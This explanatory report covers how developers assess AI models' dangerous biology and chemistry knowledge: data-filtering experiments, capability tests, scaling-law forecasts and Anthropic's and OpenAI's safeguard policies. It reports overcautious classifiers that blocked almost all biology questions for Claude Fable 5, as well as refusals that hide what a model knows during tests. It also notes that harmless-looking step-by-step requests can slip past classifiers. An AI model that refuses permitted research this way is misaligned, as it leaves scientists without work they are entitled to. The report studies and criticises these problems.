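Controls on data could slow research during an outbreak. When a new virus is spreading, laboratories in many countries need to know within days which mutations help it infect people or escape a vaccine. This data would also be valuable to someone who wanted to make a virus worse, so it is a natural candidate for the strictest level of control. Restricting only a narrow range of data reduces the number of scientists affected, but it doesn't help those who need the restricted data. The effect on their work would depend largely on how quickly laboratories could get permission, and whether those in poorer countries could get it at all. If approval took three weeks and cases were doubling every week, there would be eight times as many cases by the time work began.

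### The experiment still missing

None of these studies shows whether developers can keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by removing only the sentences that state it and leaving the science around it. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject, including the hints as well as the facts. Maiwald and colleagues left many hints in, but they measured a broad skill in models that can't read text. The experiment with the unnamed city used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the closest experiment with pretraining data concerned grammar.

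The missing experiment is to pretrain a large language model on data that omits a fact but keeps the hints to it, then test whether the model can state the fact. The facts could be harmless, such as the boiling points of individual chemicals in well-studied families, where the boiling points of neighbouring chemicals narrow down the answer. Each fact appears in few documents, so one training run could leave out hundreds of them.

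The experiment would need three versions of the model. One would train on everything, one on text without the facts, and one on text without the facts or the hints. If F, H and N are their scores on questions about the missing facts, the share that grows back is

(H − N) / (F − N)

With scores of 80, 45 and 30 percent, for example, the share would be (45 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 30 percent. Without the third version, researchers couldn't tell inference from lucky guessing. They would also want to test the models without search tools and ask every question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with a chain of thought.

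The hard part is making sure the facts are gone. A boiling point can turn up in a table, in another language or in different units, and a large model might learn it from a single surviving mention. Researchers would need training data they can search in full, which rules out most commercial models.

The experiment is fairly affordable with models of modest size. Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. Three runs at the scale of a leading model would cost far more, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several smaller sizes and extrapolate, though a larger model might not follow the trend.

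If the share stayed small as models grew, developers could remove the few documents that state a dangerous fact and keep the textbooks. If it rose, they would also have to remove the material that hints at the fact, which for many facts in biology is in the textbooks themselves.

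## Assessing hazards when abilities cannot be listed in advance

A developer can test a model only for abilities that someone has thought of, and CSET points out that the same limit applies to forecasts. But knowledge can reach a model's answer in only a few ways. The model may have it in its weights, work it out from what is there, or find it in a document or search result in its context. Someone may also add it by fine-tuning. A developer who checks all four routes still has to name the hazard, but doesn't have to guess which facts the model would combine to produce it.

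### Four routes and their tests

| Where the knowledge comes from | How to test for it | What stays open if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| stored in the weights | ask for it directly, in many wordings, without tools | the model may hold a fact that it fails to recall |
| derived from what is stored | ask for answers that no document states, both immediately and with a chain of thought | more attempts or a better prompt may succeed |
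| supplied in context | provide relevant documents, then search and other software | other documents or later tools may help more |
| added by fine-tuning | fine-tune a copy on related material and repeat the other tests | someone else may have more or better data |

It makes sense to test the model first with as much help as possible, including documents, search, software and plenty of time to reason. A model that fails under those conditions will probably fail with less help. If it succeeds, the developer can remove one kind of help at a time to find out what the model needed, which affects the choice of remedy. Data filtering removes stored knowledge and some of what a model could derive from it, but it does little about documents that a user pastes in. Outsiders can fine-tune the model as they like unless the developer keeps control of the weights.

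As CSET notes, tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, or about 3 percent after a hundred failures. Those failures also don't show how the model would do with prompts that nobody tried.

Developers also need to test models before adding safeguards, because a refusal can hide knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows this with questions on proxy knowledge in chemistry. Models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. In an open-ended version, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and its o1 with only 10 to 15 percent, although the two were about equally accurate, at 70 to 75 percent. Someone who saw only o1's refusals could have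 concluded that it knew much less than GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the lesson still applies to test design.

### A secret shortbread recipe

Suppose a biscuit company wants to know whether a model can reveal its secret shortbread recipe, which is three parts flour, two parts butter and one part sugar by weight. The company first asks for the recipe in fifty different ways, and the model never gets it right. The recipe is probably not in the model's weights, or at least not in a form the model can easily recall.

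But the model may have read the nutrition label, which shops reproduce online. For every 100 g of shortbread, the label lists 30 g of fat and 57 g of carbohydrate, including 18 g of sugars. Butter is about 82 percent fat, so 30 g of fat means about 37 g of butter. The other 39 g of carbohydrate is starch, and flour is about 72 percent starch, so the biscuits contain about 54 g of flour. The ratio of flour to butter to sugar is therefore 54 to 37 to 18, or almost exactly 3 to 2 to 1. (The total exceeds 100 g because water evaporates in the oven.) To test whether the model can work this out, the company asks it to estimate the proportions twice, once answering immediately and once writing out its steps.

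If the model hasn't memorised the label, it will fail that test too. The company then pastes the label into the prompt or lets the model search for it, and the model may now succeed because it lacked only three numbers.

For the last test, the company fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few hundred labels paired with known recipes and checks whether its estimates improve. Fine-tuning would matter more for a biscuit with ten ingredients, because the label alone wouldn't determine the proportions and the model would need a sense of what bakers usually do.

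A quiz on single facts would miss most of this. Its questions might cover how much fat is in butter, how much starch is in flour and what the label lists. Each answer is harmless, and none shows whether the model can do the calculation. Two models with similar quiz scores can differ greatly in how well they combine the facts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can probably recall much the same facts about European rivers and capitals, but Astra was far better at combining them in Subramani's puzzle.

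Tools can make up for more than missing facts. With software, a model can do exact arithmetic, try many possibilities and discard the ones that don't fit. The Claude model that traced the elliptic-curve seeds had to write and run a program to do so.

Test results depend heavily on how well the testers set up the model and its tools. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They expected 54 percent from general-purpose agents set up with little effort and 87 percent from the best agents. By these figures, a developer who tests a model with a poor setup could underestimate its score by tens of percentage points.

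Good tests of how well models use tools are slow and expensive, so *PACE* (2026) proposes predicting their results from cheaper tests. It sorts the skills needed for tool use into 11 categories, including planning, information retrieval and recovering from errors, and selects questions from ordinary benchmarks that already measure them. This could work well for comparing models, but it is riskier for ruling out a danger, because small errors in predictions about single steps can become large errors in predictions about a long task.

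### Forecasting the next model's scores

All of these tests require a trained model. To prepare safeguards in time, developers want to forecast what a larger model will do. They usually start with its pretraining loss, which is quite predictable.

The best-known evidence against this approach comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a simple curve,

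score = a·e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) did. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or took off suddenly. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores went up and down in one group's experiments and improved steadily in another's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

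The 61 percent figure comes from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-shaped curve, even though another formula might fit that curve well. So we can't conclude that 61 percent of all abilities are unpredictable. But an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning, so their way of counting is reasonable for someone who wants early warning.

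Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite the "as little as 39%" figure but also point to evidence that the link Du and colleagues found between loss and ability holds across different model designs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that one curve fitted all the sizes and training methods it compared. On several hard benchmarks, however, the models' accuracy was close to chance, so the paper instead measured how well they predicted the correct answer. A developer could forecast that measure well and still not know when the model will start getting answers right.

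Small experiments also need a lot of care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could not see a regular relation between size and loss when they tried only 4 training setups per model size. The relation was clear with 64 setups and accurate with 256. Even then, small errors in the fit grew when they extrapolated it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) observes that commercial models go through further training after pretraining, which can change their scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

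Some newer methods do better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict accuracy directly from training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which means taking the square root of Q. Q would then rise from 25 percent to 50, 71 and 84 percent with successive tenfold increases in compute.

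Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematical word problems. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore forecast how much an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

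In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the training histories of other models. The network takes a new model's scores from the first fifth of its training, and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the usual S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

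Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to measure something closer to the ability itself. They gave each model they tested worked solutions from an expert, here a stronger model, and recorded how well it predicted each token. One proxy measure was how often the expert's next token was among the tested model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps, so a proxy measure can improve before the success rate does. For 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks, the ranking from the best combination of proxy measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking on the benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary text.

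| Study | Basis of the forecast | How far ahead | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | training compute | up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | early scores and token probabilities | the last four fifths of training | 2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | average loss | the same | 3.6 |
| Patel and colleagues | proxy measures | about 18 times as much training | 2.4 |
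| Patel and colleagues | average loss | the same | 5.9 |
| Patel and colleagues | training compute | the same | 5.5 |

The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks and models differ. The errors look small partly because the scores don't vary much. On ten groups of tasks in Hu and colleagues' study, someone who always predicted a task's average score would have been off by only 2.4 to 8.8 points.

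The 18-fold forecast comes from one model with 7 billion weights and fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and Patel and colleagues tested no tasks that require tools. Their method also needs a written solution. For a dangerous task, someone would have to write one and keep it secure, and nobody can write one for an unforeseen ability.

Fine-tuning can also give early warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Snell and others, who found that fine-tuning on a task brings out an ability in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. Using only small models, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A developer who already fine-tunes a copy of each model to test the fourth route could use the same experiments for forecasting.

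Benchmark scores are still a long way from harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to bridge the gap by estimating uplift U from a model's benchmark scores B₁ to Bₙ:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Researchers would fit the weights β to past trials with people, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast exceeds a set level. This is attractive because a trial can take months, while models change from week to week. But researchers need at least as many measurements of uplift as there are weights, and very few comparable trials exist.

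### How developers and regulators decide

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale so that tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. In 2024, according to its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

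In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did so much better than its predecessor on the relevant tests that the company could not rule out that the model could give such help.

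The main protection was classifiers that read requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic didn't design them to block single, commonly available facts. Experts had advised that a model would help most with long processes that require repeated exchanges. Such processes are harder for classifiers to detect because each request can look harmless, as in the attacks on pseudonyms.

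In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar choice when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software, as "High" in biology and chemistry and added safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework gives this rating to a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this definition.

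Simple tests have since become even less useful for this decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The laboratory trial with novices was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

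Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, applies if a model can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The policy doesn't specify in advance which tests will be used to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also commits to keeping at least its 2025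 protections for models that reach these thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Because the policy doesn't specify which tests to use, developers don't have to keep using tests that no longer suit current models. The disadvantage, as the policy acknowledges, is that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The higher threshold already depends on close judgements. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one biological design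 task, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. The reviewers found no sign that any outside group had checked the company's judgement.

Governments have begun to turn such voluntary policies into rules. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers who sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, to run lighter tests at set points along the way, and to keep monitoring the model after release. Besides tests for known dangers, the code calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This is the right response to abilities nobody has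 listed, though its success depends on the testers' imagination and time. Monitoring after release can catch some of what they miss.

### Precaution and its price

Anthropic was most cautious with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifiers.

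The argument for acting without proof is that a blocked question takes up some of a user's time, while a biological attack could kill a great many people. If an unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, and safeguards that prevented half of it would be worth $50 million a year. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because people will have been using the model for months before a months-long trial produces results.

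But nobody has measured that one-in-10,000 figure. If it is really one in a million, the same safeguards are worth only $500,000 a year, and the harm they do to medical research could easily be greater. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August Anthropic cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent while still blocking most harmful and dual-use ones, so the great majority of the requests it had been diverting were probably harmless. Even after that change, Anthropic still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design away from Fable 5, and it acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use the model for their work. Research of this kind can look dangerous and still save lives. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug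 that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

"We can't rule it out" is also a poor standard for keeping restrictions in place. Tests can't prove that an ability is absent, so a developer could keep saying this indefinitely about any sufficiently capable model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might withdraw the stricter protections from Opus 4 if they turned out to be unnecessary. Such a statement means more if the developer also specifies which results would be enough to justify withdrawing them.

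A temporary precaution is easiest to justify when the developer can correct it quickly. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's classifiers within weeks, and it can exempt vetted organisations from some blocking. Both depend on the company running the model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards it later finds necessary, and anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning test therefore matters most for open models, and the developer has to run it before release.
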